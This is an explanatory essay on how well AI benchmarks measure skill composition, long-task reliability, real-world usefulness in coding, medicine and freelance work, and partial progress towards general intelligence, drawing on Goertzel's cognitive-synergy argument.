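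These are the percentages of full marks for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on the 48 skills:

| Training texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One skill | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| One or two skills | 75 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| One, two or three skills | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |

Practice with single skills barely improved the model's score on combinations of three. Practice with pairs raised it from 4% to 25%, even though the pairs came from different areas. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general skill for combining other skills, which Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't cover. The relative gains with four and five skills are real, but the absolute gains are small, and 2% is hardly different from zero. When the test used all 101 skills, the scores were a little higher, at 15% and 6%.

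Some of the improvement may be in style, since the models were imitating GPT-4, which also graded them. The team repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus and reached the same conclusions.

### Does reinforcement learning teach new combinations?

Developers now train models to reason largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model new combinations of skills or only makes it more reliable at using combinations it already had.

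Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the case that it only sharpens. They compared models before and after RL on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model with a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

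so even a 1% chance becomes 92% over 256 attempts. With one attempt, the RL-trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that lucky guesses explained few of them. It seemed that RL had made the models concentrate on solutions they could already find, and had even cost them some.

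Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested whether a model can combine skills it has learned separately. They used RL to train a model on two maths skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and factorising polynomials. Then they gave it problems that need both, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The model improved a great deal at the separate skills, but in almost every case it improved little or not at all on the problems that needed both.

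Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, think that such results come from training that never rewarded combining skills. They invented 25 operations on strings of letters, such as removing the vowels, and gave them meaningless names. A model first learned each operation separately. After RL on single operations, it got about 90% of single operations right, but under 25% of pairs and almost no sequences of three. After RL on pairs, it got about 30% of sequences of three and 15% of sequences of four, even with operations that had not appeared in RL. It also improved at Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, although it had not practised combinations there.

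In this experiment, the RL-trained model's lead over the original model on sequences of five operations grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Yue's team saw the original models catch up with more attempts because those models could already solve most of the test problems occasionally, which left little for RL to add.

Another reason is that pass@k depends heavily on the length of the problem. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time, and RL raises this to 95%. On a ten-step problem, the original model succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, so someone who samples it 1,024 times will probably see a success and conclude that RL only sharpened an existing ability. On a twenty-step problem, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, so it will almost certainly fail all 1,024 times. The trained model succeeds on 36% of single attempts,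 so the same improvement looks like a new ability.

### What the model's steps reveal

To get around this problem, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, examined the individual steps. They trained a small model from scratch on a made-up language with rules for replacing strings of symbols with shorter ones. They then trained it with RL on problems, many of which were too long to solve within its output limit by applying one rule at a time. The model learned to merge rules. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", it can replace "bae" with "a" in one move. Before RL, the model had solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, but afterwards it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

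The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before RL, the model rarely solved any of the circuits, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four levels of excess length within 16 attempts, and every solution used a valid merged step. It also applied one kind of merged step correctly on seven of nine circuits, although training had never required it.

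RL depended on earlier training to produce these methods. In the made-up language, merged steps appeared reliably only if the early training data contained runs of several reductions in a row. The same number of isolated reductions was not enough. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found no new methods. They taught a model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, by working backwards, or by a random mixture of the two. With the mixture, RL raised accuracy to at least 95%, mainly because the model learned which method suited which puzzle. With only one method, accuracy levelled off at around 50% or 60%. Still, choosing the right skill for a problem is a large part of combining skills.

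The two sides disagree more about what counts as new than about the results. Both find that practicing separate skills does not reliably teach a system to combine them. The clearest evidence comes from He, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained copies of the same models for the same number of steps, either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on sequences also improved performance on single operations, but training on single operations gave little or no help with mixed sequences.

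Practice at combining skills can help even when it doesn't include the exact combination the model will later face. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on chains of two problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Berthon and colleagues taught a model skills separately, by adding a few new "words" to its vocabulary for each skill, and the model could then use two of the skills together. But they had trained each skill on examples that mixed it with others.

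RL also seems better than imitation of correct solutions at teaching models to combine skills. On sequences of three string operations, Yuan's model never scored above 2.6% with imitation, but scored 27% with RL. Abdulsalam and colleagues suggest this is because a model that copies a successful solution also learns any invalid steps in it. RL also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so a step that is common in failures becomes less likely.

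### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even a model that joins skills perfectly has to avoid slips. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes $n$ steps without an error with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step this falls to about 37% over 100 steps:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37, \qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
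|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a model's error rate per step falls to a tenth, it can feasibly do tasks ten times as long. Ordinary benchmarks don't detect this change well. On 500 one-step questions, a model with 99% reliability makes about five errors and a model with 99.9% makes one or none, so both look saturated. On a job of 100 steps, the first would fail most of the time and the second would usually succeed. This is one reason to test agents directly on long tasks.

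Some critics, notably the AI researcher Yann LeCun, have used this arithmetic to argue that language models must fail at long tasks because they produce text one piece at a time. The argument depends on errors being independent and never being repaired, and neither condition generally holds.

Suppose that a model makes an error on a fraction $e$ of steps, and that a check after each step finds and repairs a fraction $c$ of the errors. The check also has false alarms, and spoils a fraction $f$ of the correct steps. The error rate that remains is

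$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f.$$

Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong ($e$) and a check corrects 90% of those errors ($c$). If the check never spoils a correct step, the remaining error rate is 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 90%. But if the check spoils just 1% of correct steps, the remaining error rate is 1.09%, slightly worse than with no check.

False alarms were a serious problem for early reasoning models. Sun and colleagues analysed the working of DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, and found that in about 38% of its wrong answers to the easiest problems, it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. External checks are usually safer. Sound software tests seldom reject correct code, and an agent can run them after every change. If a reliable check exists only for the finished job, the model can still start again when the result fails.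 If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 99%.

Errors also tend to cluster, because some tasks are harder than others. If a model gets every step right on half its tasks and 98% of steps right on the rest, it averages 99% per step. But it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with the 37% that independent errors would give. A model can also merge several steps into one, as Abdulsalam and colleagues' models did, which leaves fewer chances to make an error.

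A model can fail a long problem because it gives up calculating and guesses, rather than because small errors accumulate. Sun and colleagues looked at DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts to find the rank of a matrix, a routine but tedious calculation. As the matrices grew, calculation fell from about 65% of the model's working to under 40%, and guesses about the answer replaced it. The calculations it still did became more accurate. A model that calculated more reliably would not have done much better if it had given up just as early.

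### What current models combine, and where they fail

The leading models of 2026 combine skills on a scale that Skill-Mix did not test. They solved most of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, where each task requires reading a report, searching a large project and writing code. Memorised fixes are unlikely to explain all of this success.

It is harder to establish which kinds of combination remain difficult, because outsiders don't know what the leading models were trained on. The controlled experiments use small open models, and their results may not hold for larger ones. In these models, the structure of a task matters at least as much as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, removed every puzzle with the pattern $A/B+C$ from a model's Countdown training, along with the longer patterns built on it. The model learned to produce those patterns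 anyway, but it remained weak at patterns such as $A/(B-C/D)$, where it has to commit to the first division before working out the complicated part that follows. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 61% of the time when it used division patterns of this shape, compared with 77% when the complicated part came first and 88% when the work was evenly split. The weakness was smaller in a model with 7 billion parameters, for which the figures were 80%, 83% and 91%.

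He and colleagues found a larger drop on tasks that branch, where the model has to complete several lines of work and then combine the results. The models were almost perfect at the single operations involved, but when they were trained on those alone, their accuracy on whole tasks quickly fell to nearly zero as the tasks got longer. Training on whole tasks helped a lot, but accuracy still dropped steeply on problems larger than those in training. A small trial with software tools showed signs of the same pattern, in which practice with single tool calls did not reliably carry over to jobs that need several.

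Office work branches in this way all the time. Someone who writes a budget report collects figures from several people, reconciles them, and goes back to one of them when two numbers disagree. When a model falls short on office work, as all six did in Epoch AI's trial, the result alone doesn't show whether it lacked a skill, combined its skills badly, or made one slip in a long job. To find out, testers would have to give the model each part separately as well as the whole task, as Press and colleagues did with their two-part questions.

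## Do high scores predict useful work?

An ideal study of predictive validity, or how well scores predict performance outside the test, would give thirty models the same job in the same workplace and compare their results with their benchmark scores. That would be slow and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from studies that compare one kind of test with one kind of work.

A benchmark score might predict which of two models will do a job better, or what share of the job a model will do well. The ImageNet experiment showed that a test can rank models well but predict that share poorly, and the studies of work mostly suggest the same.

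### Four causes of a gap

A law firm could buy a model that scores 90% on a test of contract law and still get no more work done. The test may be unlike the job, for example because exam questions state all the relevant facts, which clients don't do. The lawyers may use the model badly, by leaving out details or ignoring correct advice. Faster drafting may only lengthen the queue for another step, because one partner has to approve every contract. Or the model may lack an ability the job requires, such as keeping a hundred-page agreement consistent.

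A researcher can isolate one of these causes by changing only one thing. Grading the same work by the test's standard and by the job's standard shows how far the two differ. Comparing a model working alone with people using it shows how much performance drops when people use it. Counting output at successive stages of production can reveal a bottleneck. Looking for a missing ability requires giving the model the whole job, with good tools and enough time, and having people judge the result as a client would.

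The causes can overlap. A test may be unlike a job because it omits a skill the job needs, and the model may also lack that skill.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed if the new code passes hidden tests. In a real project, a developer submits the fix as a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. The evaluation group METR compared these two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request.

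Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would count as 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

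Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the reported bug.

Maintainers reviewed the same code that the tests checked, so careless users and later bottlenecks cannot explain this gap. The maintainers' standard is higher than the tests'. The study can't determine whether the agents could meet that higher standard, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after feedback. METR thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

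Failing the tests predicted whether a change was a valid fix much better than passing them did. Maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 of the tasks and found a valid fix for only one task. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found far more tests that reject correct code, but it covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

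Even acceptable code is only one step towards software that people use. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports three experiments in which companies gave randomly selected developers an early AI assistant that suggested how to complete lines of code. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. Because the selection was random, the assistant probably caused the increase, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

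Current agents write whole changes on their own, and studies of them find larger effects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The 246 developers who were active in both periods increased their output slightly more than that, so new staff did not cause the rise. Most of the gain came with accumulated use of the tools, and the order to double output added little.

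A count of pull requests doesn't measure their size or value, and developers ordered to double it can do so partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality. But after the order, reviewers wrote more comments per change and had about twice as many changes to read. The study also covers only one company, whose tools improved during the same months, and it didn't measure whether customers got better software.

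In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work in conversation with the developer and 180% with autonomous agents. But according to MIT Sloan's account of the study, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found somewhat more new apps but no rise in total usage.

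Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and it would be 0 for things that are useless without each other, such as left and right shoes. In the standard formula for production with two inputs, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of $1-1/0.25=-3$. If AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$ both start at 1 and have equal weight, output is

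$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If $A$ rises by 180% to 2.8 while $H$ stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they give a figure similar to the 30% increase in releases.

Besides a bottleneck, another possible explanation is that the extra commits may be worth less than the old ones. METR's maintainers rejected many changes that worked, and a developer who has to repair such changes makes more commits without getting closer to a release. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because a minor update counts as much as a new product. New apps need time to find users, and people have limited time for apps.

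None of these studies of developers relates output to benchmark scores, so they are only indirect evidence about whether scores predict useful work. More capable generations of tools had larger effects on coding, as scores would suggest. But extrapolating from coding to finished software would have overestimated the gain about sixfold.

### Medical knowledge and the people who use it

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, directly tested how people do when they use a capable model. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+,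 or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up, in percent:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

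The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. When deciding what to do, all four groups chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with an average of 56% for the models alone.

About 26 points were lost before the model named a relevant condition, and at least another 34 between its suggestion and the participant's answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency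 care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The same models did well on the same scenarios when working alone, so a lack of medical knowledge can explain only a little of the gap. It would be unfair to blame the users for the rest, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Doctors learn to ask about them, and a model that doesn't ask lacks an ability that medical exams don't test.

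The exam scores barely predicted how well people did when using the models in this study. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, about the same conditions as the study's scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users scored below 20%. The team also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results did not predict which scenarios real people found difficult. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), the senior author Adam Mahdi compares testing with real users to the clinical trials that new medicines must pass.

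The experiment ran between August and October 2024, so its models are now old. Newer models know more medicine and may be better at asking questions, but only another experiment with people could show how much that helps.

Microsoft's results two years later are much more favourable to AI. Its system MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts. The system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

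EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes a simulation that is closer to a doctor's work than an exam is, because the system has to find out the facts for itself. However, the system gets accurate answers to whatever it asks in a simulated case, while real patients forget things or misunderstand the question. The simulation did not establish any effect on patients, and Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

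The doctors' score also depends heavily on the set-up. In an earlier version of the comparison, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the doctors' rate, so the doctors scored at most about 21%. The system's result barely changed between the two reports, but its lead shrank from more than fourfold to a little over twofold.

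The Oxford and Microsoft results are compatible. Microsoft's study is good evidence that an AI system can diagnose difficult cases when it can get the facts, so a lack of diagnostic ability is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But the study doesn't show how well people would use the system. Even trained users can fail to benefit from much of a model's ability. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

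### Tests made from paid work

Another way to improve prediction is to build the test from real work tasks. OpenAI did this with GDPval, which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own jobs. Experts grade each task by comparing the model's work with a professional's and saying which they prefer. In OpenAI's updated results, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in about 74% of comparisons.

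Artificial Analysis runs its own version, with newer models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend on how often one competitor beats another. With a lead of $d$ points, the expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

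which is 51% for a lead of nine points. The top three are therefore practically tied. Their ratings also give no direct indication of how often an employer would accept the work.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses complete freelance projects. Its makers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The projects include architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The makers excluded physical work, work whose success takes a long time to judge, and anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring.

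Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's delivered work. Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it fulfils the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%. In October 2026, Scale Labs' ranking listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% (51 of 240 projects), GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% (50) and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92% (43). The margin of error on each is about 5 points, so the order of these three is uncertain, but the rise since the launch is far too large to be chance.

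Fable 5.1 also solved 99.1% of the tasks in the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The difference between this score and its 17.92% shows why neither should be read as the share of human work that AI can do. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test whether a model's work is as good as a professional's, yet their best results are about 50 points apart. Those results come from different models, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. Many of the office jobs in GDPval produce documents, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index often require a 3D model or a video.

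### What the failures on freelance projects indicate

Among these studies, the Remote Labor Index comes closest to isolating lack of ability as the cause of failure, because the model works directly from the brief and no later step can hold up the work. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described a generous set-up in which each model gets up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it. Most of the work still fell short. Fable 5, the best model then, redesigned an engagement ring far better than its predecessors had, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional.

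Some failures may still come from how the models were tested. The improvement since 2025 partly reflects better tools and bigger budgets, so improving the tools or raising the budgets further might raise the scores again. The models also could not ask the client what a vague brief meant, as a freelancer usually can.

The graders matter as much as the tasks. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about the overall success rate of earlier models. On two newer models, its estimates were much too high:

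| Model | Automation rate according to people | According to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to deliver an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this, and AI judges are weak at the same computer skills as the models they grade. The AI judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

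Ordinary benchmarks also seem to predict which models will do more freelance work. Anthropic's successive leading models scored higher on standard tests, and their automation rates rose too, from 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2% for Opus 4.6, 15.8% for Fable 5 and 21.25% for Opus 5.5. But anyone who used the test scores to predict how much work each model would do would have been badly wrong. Knowing how long a project took a person would not have helped, because success on the index does not fall as projects get longer, contrary to the assumption behind METR's time horizon.

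An automation rate is also a poor predictor of what clients will buy. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. A client who saves money on a logo might spend it on a more ambitious website, so AI can take over some projects without reducing the total amount of paid freelance work.

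## Can partial progress towards general competence be tested at all?

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 21.25% in about a year. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI systems are about a fifth of the way to doing all such work. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suggested that there may be no sound way to measure partial progress of this kind. Ben Goertzel popularised the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) and co-designed OpenCog, a software framework for building a generally competent machine out of many interacting parts.

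The two authors thought it fairly easy to say what a finished human-level system should be able to do, such as convince judges in a text chat that it is human (the Turing test) or earn a university degree on the same terms as other students. But nobody had a good test of whether a project was 25% or 75% of the way there. Proposed tests included making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story, and learning a video game by playing it. Some researchers thought each of these captured the central problem, while others expected a narrow system to pass it with enough task-specific engineering.

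### The argument from missing components

Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation has three premises:

1. Human-level general intelligence depends on several components working closely together.
2. A system with some of these components missing performs very poorly.
3. For any single task, a simpler narrow system can do much better than such an incomplete system.

If all three are true, tests of intermediate progress favour narrow systems, and a team that has built most of a general system will score lower on them than teams that aren't trying to build one.

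Goertzel uses the term "cognitive synergy" for the way components of a mind help each other. In the essay's example, human-level intelligence needs ten components, such as different kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. A system with eight of them is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. According to the essay, this example is a simplification, and nobody has a real list of ten. There may be many routes to general intelligence, including one that needs only seven components but fails with five.

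"Tricky cognitive synergy" adds the claim that narrow systems beat incomplete general ones. Without that claim, tests might be hard for everyone but would not favour the wrong projects. The paper gives two reasons to believe it. Components that have to cooperate may be harder to build than standalone ones, or they may have to be more complicated. In its authors' own work on OpenCog, fitting an algorithm into the whole system usually took more effort than preparing a similar one for use by itself.

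The scores in this table are invented to show what the argument predicts:

| Test | Best narrow program for this test | General system, 6 of 10 components | General system, all 10 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story | 70 | 12 | 90 |
| Coffee in an unfamiliar house | 55 | 4 | 85 |
| Primary-school reading course | 65 | 14 | 95 |
| Average | 63 | 10 | 90 |

An investor comparing the narrow programs with the incomplete system would fund the narrow programs, even though only the incomplete system can become the complete one.

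### When would missing components matter so much?

Goertzel later defined cognitive synergy more exactly in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017). A mental process, such as logical inference, is "stuck" when it can't find a step likely to bring the system much closer to its goals. Two processes have more cognitive synergy the more often exactly one of them is stuck and the other can help. He conjectured, but did not prove, that processes work best together when they can translate each other's partial results with little computation but are different enough to get stuck at different times.

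A simple calculation shows how this could produce the steep drop in the example of ten components. Suppose that each of $n$ processes is stuck on half the steps of a task, independently of the others, and that the system can take a step as long as at least one process isn't stuck. Its chance of completing $m$ steps is then

$$\left(1-0.5^{\,n}\right)^m.$$

| Components | Success on 10-step tasks | Success on 100-step tasks |
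|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 85% | 21% |
| 8 | 96% | 68% |
| 10 | 99% | 91% |

On long tasks, the results are similar to Goertzel and Wigmore's example. But on short tasks, a system with six components does almost as well as a complete one, and its developers could see the score rise as they added parts. Under these assumptions, only people who tested nothing but long tasks would miss intermediate progress because of cognitive synergy. Narrow programs might still do better on short tasks, so the argument depends heavily on its third premise.

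### Objections from 2011

Several people objected in comments on the essay and on an email list that Goertzel quoted there. Russell Wallace said that any single test would inevitably be uninformative about general ability, and proposed a compound test of many tasks. Goertzel replied that the ranking would depend on how much weight each task got, and that a "grab-bag" of specialised programs would beat any general system that was not already rather advanced. His point about weights adds little if narrow programs are ahead on every task, as they are in the invented table. The grab-bag is a more serious problem, because three narrow programs combined into one product would average 63 in that table, compared with 10 for the incomplete general system.

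Richard Loosemore would be impressed by a coffee-making robot only if the same system had already learned a series of skills leading up to making coffee. Goertzel thought this sensible, but pointed out that programmers could build in the final skill and have the system reveal it gradually. That trick would work in a demonstration the developers had planned, but it would be much harder if an independent examiner chose what to teach the robot.

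Josh Jordan suggested the Hutter Prize, which rewards programs for compressing text. A compressor can store a word to which it gave probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better prediction makes the file smaller. Goertzel expected small gains from tweaks to existing compressors and very large ones from something like a human mind, but perhaps nothing in between. This now looks wrong, because language models are trained to predict the next word, which is mathematically almost the same task as compressing text, and they acquired many other abilities as their predictions improved.

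Goertzel allowed one exception. A test might be hard for narrow systems to pass if it used a wide variety of unannounced tasks and the examiners watched each system learn them. He predicted that most general systems would do very badly on it until their components reached a critical level of completeness, after which their scores would jump and then keep rising steadily. He called this jump the "AGI Sputnik Moment".

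### Language models and the third premise

In 2011, separate programs usually translated, summarised and classified text. A single language model now does all three. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, called the breadth of general models unprecedented, but considered them far from complete and noted that they did not yet beat specially trained models on every standard language benchmark. He also quoted his earlier statement that nobody had achieved abstract reasoning or complex language processing with systems of this broad type, and added that "part of this is not true anymore".

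More recent comparisons are often less favorable to specialist models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested reasoning about experimental evidence and found an average accuracy of 37.3% for 24 general models and 25.0% for four science models. Extra training in a field can even lower a model's performance in that field. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B with additional medical training did worse than its general counterpart on both of the medical jargon benchmarks tested.

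Size explains some of these results. In *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a general science model scored 72.7 on a task about protein function, while a specialised biology model scored 19.8. Both had trained on the same biological information, but the general model was much larger and trained on a more fluently written version of it. This supports the objection to Goertzel and Wigmore, who expected the simpler system to do better.

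Without extra training, general models do not always outperform specialist ones. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) tested general image models on chest X-rays and found an average AUROC of 50.4%, which is no better than guessing. Training on the task raised this to 84.5%, close to the best medical model. On the other five sets of medical images, general models with such training beat the best medical model, usually by a wide margin. The best model for a specialist task may therefore be a general model with some extra training.

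Generality can still have drawbacks. Multiplying with any language model, for example, is still more expensive than using a pocket calculator. Performance can also suffer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models' scores in separate tests of each field with their scores as general agents. Most lost between 10% and 30% of their scores in the general setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 60% on reasoning tasks.

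These comparisons are an imperfect test of the third premise, because many of today's specialised models are adapted from general ones. But the premise covers "any" task, and experience with language tasks is enough to show that it is too strong. The correlations between benchmarks are also evidence against it. In 2011 Goertzel could say that programs that solved verbal analogies had no other useful abilities, but that is not true of language models.

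### Are language models incomplete general systems?

Goertzel can reply that language models were never partial general intelligences. In 2023 he called them "narrow AIs" whose scope is broad compared with any individual human mind. He also called them "closed-scope", because he thinks they can handle only the kinds of task that people have already recorded on the internet. If he is right, their success is that of a very large narrow system and does not refute the 2011 argument.

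This reply could make the argument true by definition. If an incomplete system is classed as narrow because it performs well, no result could show that incomplete general systems perform well. Avoiding this requires another way to tell narrow systems from incomplete general ones. Goertzel's criterion is whether a system can generalise to situations qualitatively unlike those it has seen, which unfamiliar tasks can test at least roughly.

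ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions, is close to the exception he allowed in 2011. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. The organisation that runs the benchmark warns that even a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Someone who considers Astra narrow could argue that the environments resembled its training more than they appeared to. If they did not, Astra can handle unfamiliar tasks, and it is either nearly complete or a counterexample to the claim that incomplete systems can hardly do anything.

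### The abilities that are still missing

Language models have made measurable progress, so the best way to defend Goertzel and Wigmore's argument is to apply it to what the models still lack, such as the ability to learn on the job. A new employee has to remember what went wrong last week and judge which lessons are worth keeping. An AI system with good memory but poor judgement would keep its bad habits along with its good ones, and without memory, even a system with good judgement would have nothing to build on. Adding only one of these abilities might hardly improve a system's performance on a month-long job. Developers could then see steady gains on short exams without knowing how far they were from a system that can learn a job.

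Goertzel similarly argued in 2023 that crudely attaching a long-term memory to a language model would not enable it to pursue long-term goals in a complex environment. *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, his 2026 appeal for collaborators, gives a newer list of missing abilities, including memory that persists between episodes, reasoning that can inspect its own intermediate steps, and a flexible way to divide attention between goals. He repeats that the large benefits come only when all the parts work together, and says that chasing short-term rewards makes such a system very hard to build. A reader replied that coding agents already do something like inspecting their own reasoning, because they write programs, run them and correct them.

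There is some evidence for this defence. Practising skills separately often fails to teach models to combine them. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, and cognitive synergy would predict such a large gain from one added component. But Astra was already far from useless without the adapter, and the improvement did not require redesigning the whole system.

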